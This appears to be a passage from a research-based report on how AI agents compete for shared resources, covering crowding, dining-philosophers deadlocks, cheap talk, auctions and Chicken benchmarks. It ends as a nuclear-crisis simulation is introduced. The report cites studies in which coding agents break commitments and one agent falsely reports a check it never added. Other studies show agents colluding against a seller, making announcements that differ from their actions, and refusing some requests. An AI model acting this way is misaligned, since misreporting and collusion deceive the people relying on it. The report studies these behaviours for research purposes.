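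The servers could complete eight jobs, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. Agents that choose independently with the same probability can complete at most 7.40 on average, by choosing A 74% of the time. Selfish agents that knew the capacities and the number of rivals would do only slightly worse. In the symmetric equilibrium, each would choose A 81% of the time, and they would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

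The researchers ran 24 groups for each of five models, or 216 decisions per model.

| Model | Chose A | Chose B | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 215 | 1 | 6.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 216 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 216 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 212 (4 refusals) | 0 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 69 | 147 | 4.88 |

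Agents from four models crowded server A and left B, the smaller server, almost unused, while Gemini's agents crowded B. Self-interest does not explain the crowding at A, because if the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. An agent that had predicted the others' choices would have gone to B, whereas agents in the channel game lose time because each correctly pursues its own advantage.

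Ezaki and colleagues attribute the loss to the agents' identical inputs. Copies of a model that receive the same prompt choose each option with the same probabilities, and if those probabilities strongly favour one server, nearly all the agents go there. To test this on the final-round conditions of their experiments, they estimated the probabilities from eleven groups and predicted the result of a twelfth. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs.

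Giving agents more shared information did not reliably help. Telling them that nine agents were competing did not change Haiku's unanimous choice of A, and it made Luna choose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another. In a separate test without any failure, twelve groups of sixteen Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In every group, all sixteen agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all returned to A. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly retried A, and the jobs finished sooner.

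Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, helped two of the models. Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 completed jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. In a further test, the researchers used the same set of numbers but gave all nine agents in a group the same one. Sol then completed 5.12 jobs and Gemini 5.50, compared with 7.25 for both when the numbers differed within each group. The overall share of requests to each server was almost the same in both conditions, so the gain came from differences between agents in the same group.

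The other models made little use of the numbers. Luna and Haiku still nearly always chose A, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku spread its requests only when it had an explicit rule. When the rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight jobs because some groups had more agents with numbers below 0.22 than others.

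Crowding did harm only because the deadline was so close. When Luna and Haiku had a second round, or when only six jobs remained, they lost nothing by choosing A together. There was also no penalty for attempts or for waiting before the deadline, so the experiment doesn't show how long agents would hold out against each other, but it is relevant to how to spread out their retries. Jitter also gives each agent a different random number, but the retry software applies the number itself, so jitter works whether or not the model would have used the number.

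## Rules, messages and prices that end a contest early

The nine agents that crowded one server lost jobs because they reasoned alike from the same information. When each agent needs two resources at once, acting alike can stop all of them permanently. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set as a student exercise in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat and picks them up one at a time. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for another that a neighbour won't release.

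In a deadlock, no agent can proceed because each is waiting for something another holds. Two software agents are deadlocked if A has locked a file and needs the test server, while B has locked the server and needs the file.

### Why identical agents get stuck

If the philosophers all follow the same program, act in step and make no random choices, they always do the same thing. When one puts its fork back, so do the other four, and all five reach for the same side again. Lehmann and Rabin prove in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no such program can guarantee that the philosophers avoid deadlock if nothing tells them apart and nobody directs them. Some programs that allow random choices ensure that every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1. Computer scientists use the term symmetry breaking for anything that makes identical agents act differently.

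One way to prevent deadlock is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. In a deadlock, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by its neighbor. The numbers would have to rise all the way around the table and end where they began, which is impossible.

A random delay before reaching for the first fork also helps, because one philosopher may get both forks before its neighbours start. Delays make deadlock rarer but can't rule it out unless a philosopher also puts the first fork back when it can't get the second.

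A label that only tells agents apart may not be enough to end a contest. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of a language model eight targets to collect within ten steps. An agent collected a target only if the other had not chosen it in the same step. With randomness in the model's output switched off, the pair never finished, even when one agent was the "Leader" and the other the "Follower", because those names don't determine which target each agent should take.

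Random choice also has limits. Two agents that choose among eight targets with the same probabilities pick the same one at least an eighth of the time, and they clear all eight in the minimum of four steps at most 27% of the time. With some randomness restored, pairs that only reasoned about the task finished in time in 41% of runs, and pairs that tried to predict each other's choices did so in 73%. When the prompt told each agent to use the scene to divide the targets and take the share that matched its role, success rose to 99%.

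Agents without labels can rank themselves by drawing random numbers and sharing them. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested this on neural networks that earned a reward only if they chose different actions. Pairs that ranked themselves this way always succeeded, while pairs without a ranking succeeded about half the time.

### Language models as dining philosophers

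In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. Five copies of one model played for up to 30 steps. In each step, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it held or wait. It could see only the state of its own two forks. The prompt asked the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The researchers ran each test 20 or 30 times and compared the models with agents that acted at random. The table shows how often each group deadlocked.

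| Agents | All act at once | All act at once, one round of messages | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 90% | 87% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | – | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time without messages, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although the gap for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. In one run with three GPT-5.2 agents, all three reasoned that a consistent order would help, and each then took the fork on its right. A consistent order prevents deadlock only if it applies to the forks themselves, not to each agent's own left and right. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still averaged about 0.45 meals per step for the whole table, compared with 0.30 for random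 choice, so they used the forks well until they deadlocked.

When agents acted one at a time and saw the result of each previous move, three of the models no longer deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs. It waited in about 36% of its moves in those runs, compared with 11% for Gemini in runs without deadlock. In the runs that lasted until the time limit, Claude's agents alternated between waiting and trying unsuccessfully to take a fork. None ever held two forks, and none released one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a long period without progress as a deadlock, so their definition includes these standoffs as well as the usual case in which every agent holds one fork. Grok 4.1 showed a milder form of the same behaviour.

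The researchers then varied the rules, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often. The agents acted at the same time in all of these tests.

| Condition (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Runs with deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
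| Prompt with a fixed order | 0% | 0.73 |
| Prompt with random delays | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt without any stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

The fixed-order prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, so the five could never all be holding the fork on the same side. With this prompt, agents at a table of five ate the most meals but shared them unequally. It scored 0.41 on a fairness scale where 1 means every agent ate equally often, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. The random-delay prompt told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of reaching for a free fork. This also prevented deadlock, but the agents ate fewer than half as many meals.

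Three rounds of messages produced about four times as many meals per step as one round, but needed four to five times as many model calls. Meals per call therefore hardly changed, and agents that paid for each call would have gained little. The comparison also changed both the number of rounds and the timing of messages. According to an earlier version of the paper, messages in the single-round tests arrived one step late, after the sender had moved. In the three-round tests, the agents finished talking before anyone moved.

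Results improved with ten agents, although larger groups did much worse on a shared channel. Each new philosopher brings another fork, so competition for each fork does not increase. A full deadlock also requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side. If agents chose their first fork by tossing a coin, a group of five would all choose the same side one time in 16, and a group of ten one time in 512.

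### Does the protocol or the model decide?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the deadlocks are caused by the protocol, meaning the rules under which the agents act and communicate, rather than by a lack of ability in the models. Their strongest evidence is that adding one paragraph to the prompt reduced Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to zero. Giving Gemini's agents a memory of the last three or five steps made no clear difference, so missing information about past steps doesn't explain the failures.

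This shows that the protocol matters a great deal, but the model matters too. Under the standard protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models. When agents moved one at a time, three models never deadlocked, while Claude did in most runs. The new prompts and the extra rounds of messages were tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 runs each, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Only the test with ten agents included a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, whose deadlock rate fell from 77% to 17%.

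The experiment also doesn't test a war of attrition, because the agents shared a goal and the only penalty for waiting was using up some of the 30 steps. An agent that released a fork helped the group and gave up no prize of its own. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can break symmetry, not how long they would hold out against a rival.

The models are also old by now. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) notes that earlier research found that models of GPT-5.2's generation coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners. It reports strong results for newer coding agents in a cooperative cooking game, including on tasks where partners had to form a convention during play. Those agents wrote programs to play the game instead of choosing each move themselves, so the improvement may not carry over to the dining philosophers problem.

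### Random delays that turn out alike

Agents can all follow the same random rule without trouble if their choices are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) traces overload to agents that reason similarly about the same history and so make the same choices. Asking agents to choose randomly may not prevent this, because a language model may base its "random" choice on something in its input.

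*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) showed this with newer models than those in DPBench. Four agents each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best when about a third of them took part. Each prompt also included an ID, a long string of digits and letters irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the ID as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

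Basing the choice on an agent's ID worked about as well as independent random choice when each agent had a different random ID. When all four agents had the same ID, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% for independent choices. When IDs began with their creation time, agents took part too often, more than 90% of the time, because recently created IDs of this kind all fall in the lowest third.

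Telling agents explicitly to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem but did not remove it. Groups with a shared ID were still unanimous 61% of the time for Sol and 69% for Gemini, compared with an expected 18% and 40%. When each agent instead received its own random number, labelled as a random seed, both models always followed it.

A retry instruction such as "wait a random time" carries the same risk. Two agents that see the same ticket number might choose the same delay and collide again, a problem that ordinary jitter avoids.

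### Messages that bind nobody

Agents that can talk could agree on who goes first, but usually nothing forces an agent to do what it announces. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. How useful these messages are depends on what the agents want. The philosophers share a goal, so each has reason to announce its plan honestly. Whether an agent in Chicken plans to hold or yield, it gains if its rival yields, so it would send "I will hold" in either case.

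Identical agents with a shared goal may fail to settle who goes first because they send the same message at the same time. Suppose two agents each choose at random between "I'll go first" and "you go first". Half the time they send the same message and settle nothing. If they have three rounds, the chance that they fail in all of them is one in eight.

Selfish agents can settle a contest by using messages to toss a coin, though not by simply announcing their intentions, which they can fake without penalty. Suppose A and B contend for the GPU, which is worth $60 to each, and both send a 0 or a 1 at the same moment. If the digits match, A gets the GPU, and otherwise B does. As long as one agent picks its digit at random, the other wins half the time whatever it sends. The loser then expects the winner to stay, so it does best to yield at once. Each agent gains $30 on average, compared with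 nothing in the random waiting contest.

The agents must send their digits simultaneously, because an agent that saw its rival's digit first could choose the winner. The rule for picking the winner also matters, because if the highest number won, a selfish agent would always announce the highest number available.

Even agents with a shared goal don't always do what they announce. In DPBench, stated and actual moves matched 76% of the time. The earlier version of the paper reported only 29% for five GPT-5.2 agents with one round of messages. If five agents each kept to their plans 76% of the time, independently of one another, all five would do so in about a quarter of steps. This does limited harm in the dining philosophers problem, because a single agent that departs from a bad shared plan can prevent a deadlock.

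Broken promises do more damage when agents build on each other's work. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each added a feature to the same software project. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested the result.

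Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

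The researchers also examined 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and had no way to inspect the first agent's copy of the code.

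The agreements that worked were specific. Partners confirmed a division of the work to each other, assigned exact ranges of lines, or chose between fully described alternatives. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, and other pairs in 52%. Early planning may not have caused the difference, since agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other ways. The models date from 2025. Like the philosophers, these agents had no competing interests, and agents that each wanted the same lines for themselves would have had more reason to break an agreement.

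### Selling the resource to the highest bidder

A coin toss ends a contest quickly but ignores how much each agent values the resource. A sale can be just as quick and take those values into account. In a second-price sale, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not what it pays if it does. Its best bid is its true value, because a higher bid could change its result only by making it win at a price above that value, and a lower bid only by making it lose a profitable purchase.

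Suppose the GPU is worth $30 to A and $54 to B, and each agent knows only its own value. B wins both the waiting game and the sale. Waiting would cost each agent $11.60, whereas in the sale B gets the GPU immediately for $30. B pays more in the sale than it would have lost by waiting, but the revenue equivalence principle implies that the two amounts are equal on average.

In the sale, unlike the waiting game, somebody receives the money, an average of $20 if values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $60. If the machine's owner returns $10 to each agent regardless of the bids, the owner breaks even on average, and each agent expects to gain $20, compared with $15 from a coin toss and $10 from the waiting game. Every agent does better than with a coin toss, however much it values the GPU. The advantage is smallest for an agent that values the GPU at $30, which still gains an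 extra $2.50.

The refund must not depend on the bids. If each agent got back half the price paid, the loser would receive 50 cents for every dollar it bid and would have a reason to exaggerate.

A sale also needs agents that can pay and someone both sides trust to collect the bids. The agent whose user is willing to spend the most wins, even if another agent's job is more urgent.

### Bidding for shares

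When a resource can be divided, agents can bid for shares of it. In a proportional sale, each agent pays its bid and receives the same fraction of the resource as its bid is of the total. Take the block of 100 GPU-hours, worth $1 an hour to both A and B. If A bids x and B bids y, A's payoff in dollars is

100x/(x + y) − x

A small increase in x raises the first term at a rate of 100y/(x + y)². In equilibrium this rate equals 1, because otherwise A would gain by changing its bid. The same holds for B, so both bid $25. Each gets 50 hours and a net gain of $25, so half the block's value goes to the seller. With n equal agents, the seller receives a fraction (n − 1)/n of the value, or 90% with ten agents.

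This sale doesn't always put the resource to its best use. If an hour is worth only 50 cents to B, A gets 67 hours and B gets 33. Together these are worth $83, but A could have made $100 from the whole block. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a result that selfish bidding in such a sale never loses more than a quarter of the possible value.

Yao and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro to run agents that bid in repeated proportional sales and played a market game in which firms choose how much to produce. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt.

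| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit in this round only | Settled at the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximise total profit over all rounds | Changed their actions slowly, with results that depended on the first moves |
| No information about the number of rounds | Behaved unstably, somewhere between the two patterns above |
| Maximise total profit over ten rounds, with advice on bidding low together | Lowered their bids and came close to the highest joint profit |

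In the example for the last prompt, the resource was worth 2 to each of two agents. The equilibrium bid was 0.5, which left each with a profit of 0.5 per round. One agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder received only a third of the resource but made a profit of 0.57, because it paid only 0.1. It decided to stay at 0.1, expecting the other agent to follow, which would give both a profit of 0.9.

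Yao and colleagues call this cooperation and describe it as a general tendency of agents that play several rounds and know that both can gain. But the prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, a recommendation to bid low as a signal, and an instruction to punish a partner that exploited them. The result is mainly evidence that the agents could carry out a suggested strategy. The prompt that mentioned only the long-term goal produced no comparable shift.

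Low bidding is also fragile. If both agents bid 0.1, either could raise its earnings for that round from 0.9 to 1.21 by bidding 0.35 instead. In the market game, an agent began to abandon cooperation in the ninth of ten rounds and played purely for itself in the last. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total.

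To the seller, the agents' behavior amounts to collusion. It can also distort how the resource is divided. If A values each GPU-hour at $1, B values it at 50 cents and both agree to bid the same small amount, each gets 50 hours. The block then yields $75 in value, less than the $83 it yields when both bid selfishly.

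## How trained agents yield in experimental games

Agents that contend repeatedly can learn from the results which of them should yield, even without a shared rule, a message or a price. In the simplest kind of learning, an agent chooses an action more often if it has brought high rewards. In the Chicken game between A and B, this usually moves the agents away from the random equilibrium, in which each holds with probability 1/3, and towards one in which the same agent always yields.

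### Two learners in Chicken

With the earlier payoffs, A earns an average of 5 − 15q dollars more by holding than by yielding if B holds with probability q. Suppose chance has moved the agents slightly off balance, so that A holds 35% of the time and B 32%. Holding now earns A 20 cents more than yielding, but B 25 cents less. A starts to hold more often, which makes holding worse for B, so B holds less often, which makes holding better for A.

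The table shows this process under exponential learning. Each agent keeps a running score for each action, based on what that action would have earned on average. The agent's odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with that action's score. In this example, each extra dollar that holding would have earned in a round raises the odds of holding by about 10%.

| Rounds of learning | A's chance of holding | B's chance of holding |
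|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 32% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
| 15 | 92% | 1% |
| 20 | 99% | under 0.1% |

If A and B began with the same probabilities and learned from average outcomes, they would stay alike and settle at 1/3. But if each agent learns only from its own contests, chance differences in their results will usually make their probabilities diverge.

In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) prove that, for a family of learning rules that includes this one, every strict Nash equilibrium attracts learners that start close enough to it. An equilibrium is strict if each player would earn less by changing only its own action. The two equilibria in which one agent holds and the other yields are strict, but the random equilibrium isn't, because each agent earns the same there whether it holds or yields.

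Which of the two strict equilibria the agents reach depends on where they start, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. The theorem also applies to idealised learners that adjust continuously and know what every action would have earned. An agent that knows only its own payoffs may take longer to settle or may settle on a different outcome.

Maynard Smith's argument that only a random strategy can be stable in a contest between equals describes one population whose members meet at random. If more than a third of such a population holds, yielding becomes the better choice for every member, and the share that holds falls back. A and B are two separate learners, each adapting only to the other, so his argument does not apply to them. A network trained by self-play, that is, against copies of itself, resembles the single population unless its input identifies which player it is. With that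 label, it can learn to hold as one player and yield as the other.

### Learning how long to wait

The result for Chicken doesn't carry over directly to the war of attrition, because Nalebuff and Riley's doubt about untested threats applies to learners too. If A has learned to yield at once, B wins however long it was prepared to wait, so the equilibrium isn't strict and B's results give it no reason to stay patient. B's persistence time could then drift down. If it fell to five minutes, with the GPU worth $60 and waiting costing $1 a minute, A could gain $55 by outlasting B, and the roles might reverse. If A occasionally stayed on as an experiment, B would gain from being patient, which would help to preserve the equilibrium.

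In self-play, no fixed waiting time before yielding is stable. If each new version of an agent learns the best reply to the previous version, the waits lengthen until they reach an hour. The next version then yields at once, and the cycle begins again.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues at DeepMind studied training in games with cycles of this kind, such as rock-paper-scissors, the simplest example. Self-play in these games can produce agents that beat their latest rival but lose to earlier ones, so they keep changing without getting stronger. The researchers instead trained populations of agents, in which each new agent learned to play against a weighted mixture of existing ones. In their best method, an agent practised only against rivals that it already beat or tied, which kept the population varied.

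### The claim that DeepMind's agents learned to withdraw

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, cite the paper by Balduzzi and colleagues as evidence of something quite different. They use evolutionary game theory to discuss how people and AI might adapt to each other. They write that DeepMind applied the principles of the war of attrition to resource allocation, and that agents competing for limited computing power developed "sophisticated withdrawal strategies" based on costs and on predictions of what their opponents would do. Such a result would be direct evidence of learned yielding.

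The cited paper doesn't support the claim. Its experiments use two games, neither of which involves waiting or withdrawal. In Colonel Blotto, two players simultaneously divide ten coins each among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player that wins more areas wins the game. In differentiable Lotto, each agent places weighted points called "servers" on a plane to attract points called "customers". Balduzzi and colleagues describe these as resource allocation games and compare training methods under a fixed budget of computation, but the agents don't compete for that computation.

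Blotto resembles an all-pay auction in that coins placed in an area are spent whether or not they win it. However, coins have no value outside the game, so a player saves nothing by holding them back. Both games are also zero-sum, so one player's loss is always the other's gain. In a war of attrition, both agents can lose, and dissipation depends on that possibility.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also built a simulation that includes a war of attrition between a person and an AI system. With their settings for Anthropic's Claude, it ends in a convention for sharing the resource. The simulation represents Claude by six traits, such as cooperation and tolerance of cost. The researchers took some of the default values from published studies and tests, and assumed those for learning and autonomy. The result follows from these settings and is not an observation of how Claude behaves.

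### A language model in an explicit war of attrition

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had language models play a war of attrition. Two agents running Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, decided at each step whether to continue or surrender. The prize was worth 5 to each, and both had this information. Waiting subtracted 2 from an agent's payoff at the first step, and each later step subtracted half as much as the one before. If both were still in the contest at step 30, the game ended and neither received the prize, but the subtractions for waiting still applied.

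The contest is unusual because the cost of waiting halves at each step. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, never exceeds 4, so an agent that wins the prize of 5 always comes out at least 1 ahead. After three steps an agent has paid 3.5, and waiting until the end would cost it less than 0.5 more, so staying is worthwhile if its rival has even a 10% chance of surrendering first. With a flat cost of 2 a step, three steps would already have cost more than the prize.

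The game has subgame perfect equilibria in which one agent surrenders at the start and the other never does. Backward induction doesn't rule them out, because the limit stops both agents at the same moment, and their last decision is a game of Chicken. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomize. Each surrenders at a given step with probability c/(V + c), where c is the cost of the next step, by the earlier formula for contests in rounds. The table assumes that the agents can surrender before incurring any cost.

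| Step | Cost of continuing | Chance that each agent surrenders | Contests that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 28.6% | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.8% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2.4% | 25% |
| 29 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 24% |

Theory therefore predicts that about 71% of contests end within the first three decisions. Another 24% last until the game stops them, because waiting soon costs so little that agents have almost no reason to surrender. In 10% of all contests, both agents surrender at the same step before then, usually the first. Together with the contests that the game stops, these leave about a third of all contests without a winner. If the first payment were unavoidable, 47% would last to the end. With a flat cost of 2, practically none would reach step 30.

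Before any extra training, the Gemma agents tended to end the game early, but a notable share of games ended in mutual surrender, especially near the limit. This resembles the random equilibrium, though it could also result from errors, because the software treated an agent's failure to give a usable answer as a decision to continue. Huh and Mohapatra note that such errors increased the number of mutual surrenders at the final step, particularly when they fed the game's numbers to an untrained model through a separate module instead of as text.

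The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples from the games. The training rewarded correct answers to questions about payoffs, good replies to an opponent's action, and play that another copy of the model rated highly. It also favoured pairs of strategies that formed the intended equilibrium. Afterwards, mutual surrenders fell to zero, and games in which only one agent surrendered became more common.

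A pair playing the random equilibrium would have left about a third of games without a winner, so the fine-tuned agents had found some way to act differently from each other. Both used the same trained model, but each was told which player it was, and they could exchange messages. Either would be enough to break the symmetry. When the researchers removed the memory system, or the stage in which agents reflected on the last result, the fine-tuned model did only about as well as the untrained one.

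Huh and Mohapatra also tested a version based on Gieczewski's model, in which costs change with conditions both agents can see. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, but the games lasted longer. This fits Gieczewski's equilibrium, in which very short contests are rare.

These experiments are better evidence that a model can learn an assigned equilibrium than that it would yield in its own interest, because the prompts specified which solution to aim for and the training rewarded the agents for reaching it. Because the cost of waiting fell rapidly, the agents also never faced a long contest in which each further minute cost as much as the first.

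### Talking without settling who goes first

Fine-tuning was less successful in Chicken. Huh and Mohapatra asked pairs of agents to reach one of the two equilibria in which one holds and the other yields. Both the original and the fine-tuned agents had difficulty, even with several rounds of messages. The agents wrote sensible messages and generally aimed for an equilibrium, but they often failed to carry it out.

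The researchers then added another copy of the model as a game designer. It could see both players' private information, add statements to their instructions and change the number of message rounds, but it couldn't change the payoffs. After the researchers fine-tuned the designer too, the players always reached one of the intended equilibria. They did not always do so with an untrained designer.

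The designer's brief additions also worked for pairs of agents from separate training runs. With these additions and two rounds of messages, a fine-tuned agent could coordinate with an untrained one. This suggests that the benefit came more from a rule that both players could read than from a habit that two particular agents had learned together.

Training only one agent gives a different result. Huh and Mohapatra trained one agent to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The trained agent learned to exploit the opponent's predictable choices and earned significantly more. In a waiting contest, an agent can exploit its rival in the same way if it learns that the rival is slightly less patient than the random equilibrium requires.

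The earlier experiments with silhouettes of opponents suggest that people don't automatically turn a visible difference into a rule for who yields either. The results are only loosely comparable, because the men in those wars of attrition played for money, whereas the Gemma agents had an assigned equilibrium to aim for.

### Chicken with a crash to avoid

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of Chicken games. It is a benchmark of 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each with the payoffs of a simple two-player game, and 379 of them are Chicken. In one story with Chicken payoffs, the security chiefs of two payment networks discover that someone has altered their shared ledger. Each would prefer to stay quiet while the other reports the problem, but if both stay quiet, both face disaster.

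Cobben and colleagues gave the same model each side's story separately and asked for one decision each time. Across 15 models, both sides yielded in 77% of the Chicken stories, and exactly one side yielded in 13%. In the remaining 10%, either both held or at least one answer was unusable. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Both yield | Exactly one yields | Both hold or unusable answer |
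|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 27% | 31% | 42% |

The most cautious models yielded far more often than a selfish player should. In the GPU version of Chicken, if B held only 3% of the time, A would average $9.40 by holding and $4.85 by yielding. In 94% of these stories, though, mutual yielding gives the two sides at least as high a combined payoff as any other outcome. But in a waiting contest without a rule for ties, the resource would go unused if both agents left at once.

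A stubborn model also benefits from facing a cautious one. When Cobben and colleagues combined Qwen3 8B's decisions with those of other models, the pair reached the best joint outcome in Chicken 19 percentage points more often than when both decisions came from Qwen3 8B, probably because most of the other models yielded when it held. This outcome is better for the pair than a crash, but the side that yields gets less than it would have if both had yielded.

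In Chicken, most models made much the same choices with or without the story. When the researchers replaced it with a bare table of payoffs, the rate of best joint outcomes changed by no more than five percentage points for eight of the models. Grok became much more cautious, and its rate rose from 54% to 92%. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, most models almost always refused to cooperate when there was no story. Each player in that game does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate.

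The models' written reasoning suggests that they yield in Chicken to prevent a catastrophe, a motive that appears more often there than in any of the benchmark's other games. A single crash that is worse than any other outcome gives a cautious agent a clear reason to yield. In a war of attrition, each extra minute of waiting does only a little harm, so an agent that avoids disasters might still wait far too long. In many of the stories, yielding is also the responsible choice, such as reporting a fault, whereas an agent that gives up a GPU just leaves its user with a slower machine.

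In a test with six models, Cobben and colleagues added text to the prompt describing either a message from the other side or a binding contract. When told that the other side would yield, models often held. The rate at which both held rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Each agent's choice was reasonable given what it had been told, but harm arose because both sides received the same reassurance. A message telling one agent to hold and the other to yield would have been useful.

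### Cooperation when the end is known

None of the Chicken stories lets an agent respond to its rival's earlier moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested repeated play with 25 models, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. The models differed most clearly in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot versions of the game.

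In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a selfish agent should refuse to cooperate whatever it expects its rival to do, so the game is not a contest over who yields. An agent in Chicken should yield if it expects its rival to hold firm. Affonso's results are still useful because they show how models respond to a partner's behaviour and to a known last round.

Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner had refused. If it behaved this way in repeated Chicken, it wouldn't keep yielding to a rival that always holds, as B did under simple learning. It would punish the rival by holding too, which would leave both worse off, and two such agents could stay in conflict for a long time after one accidental clash.

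The ten-round games also show which models plan for the end. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the last round, because a partner can't retaliate afterwards, and therefore none in earlier rounds. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

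A model with Gemini 3 Pro's pattern accounts for the last round being different, but doesn't reason back from there to the first round. This matters in a war of attrition when one agent has a known token budget, because the threat to use the whole budget fails only if both agents reason all the way back. An agent that looks only one round ahead might keep waiting until its budget is nearly gone.

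A model's behaviour under one description of a game is a poor guide to its behaviour under another. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated when Affonso presented the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the options. In the stories used by Cobben and colleagues, both sides cooperated in 49% of cases when the same model decided for both. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, GPT-5 Nano again almost never cooperated.

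### Crises in which no model withdrew

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, reports the opposite of the cautious behaviour in the Chicken stories. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

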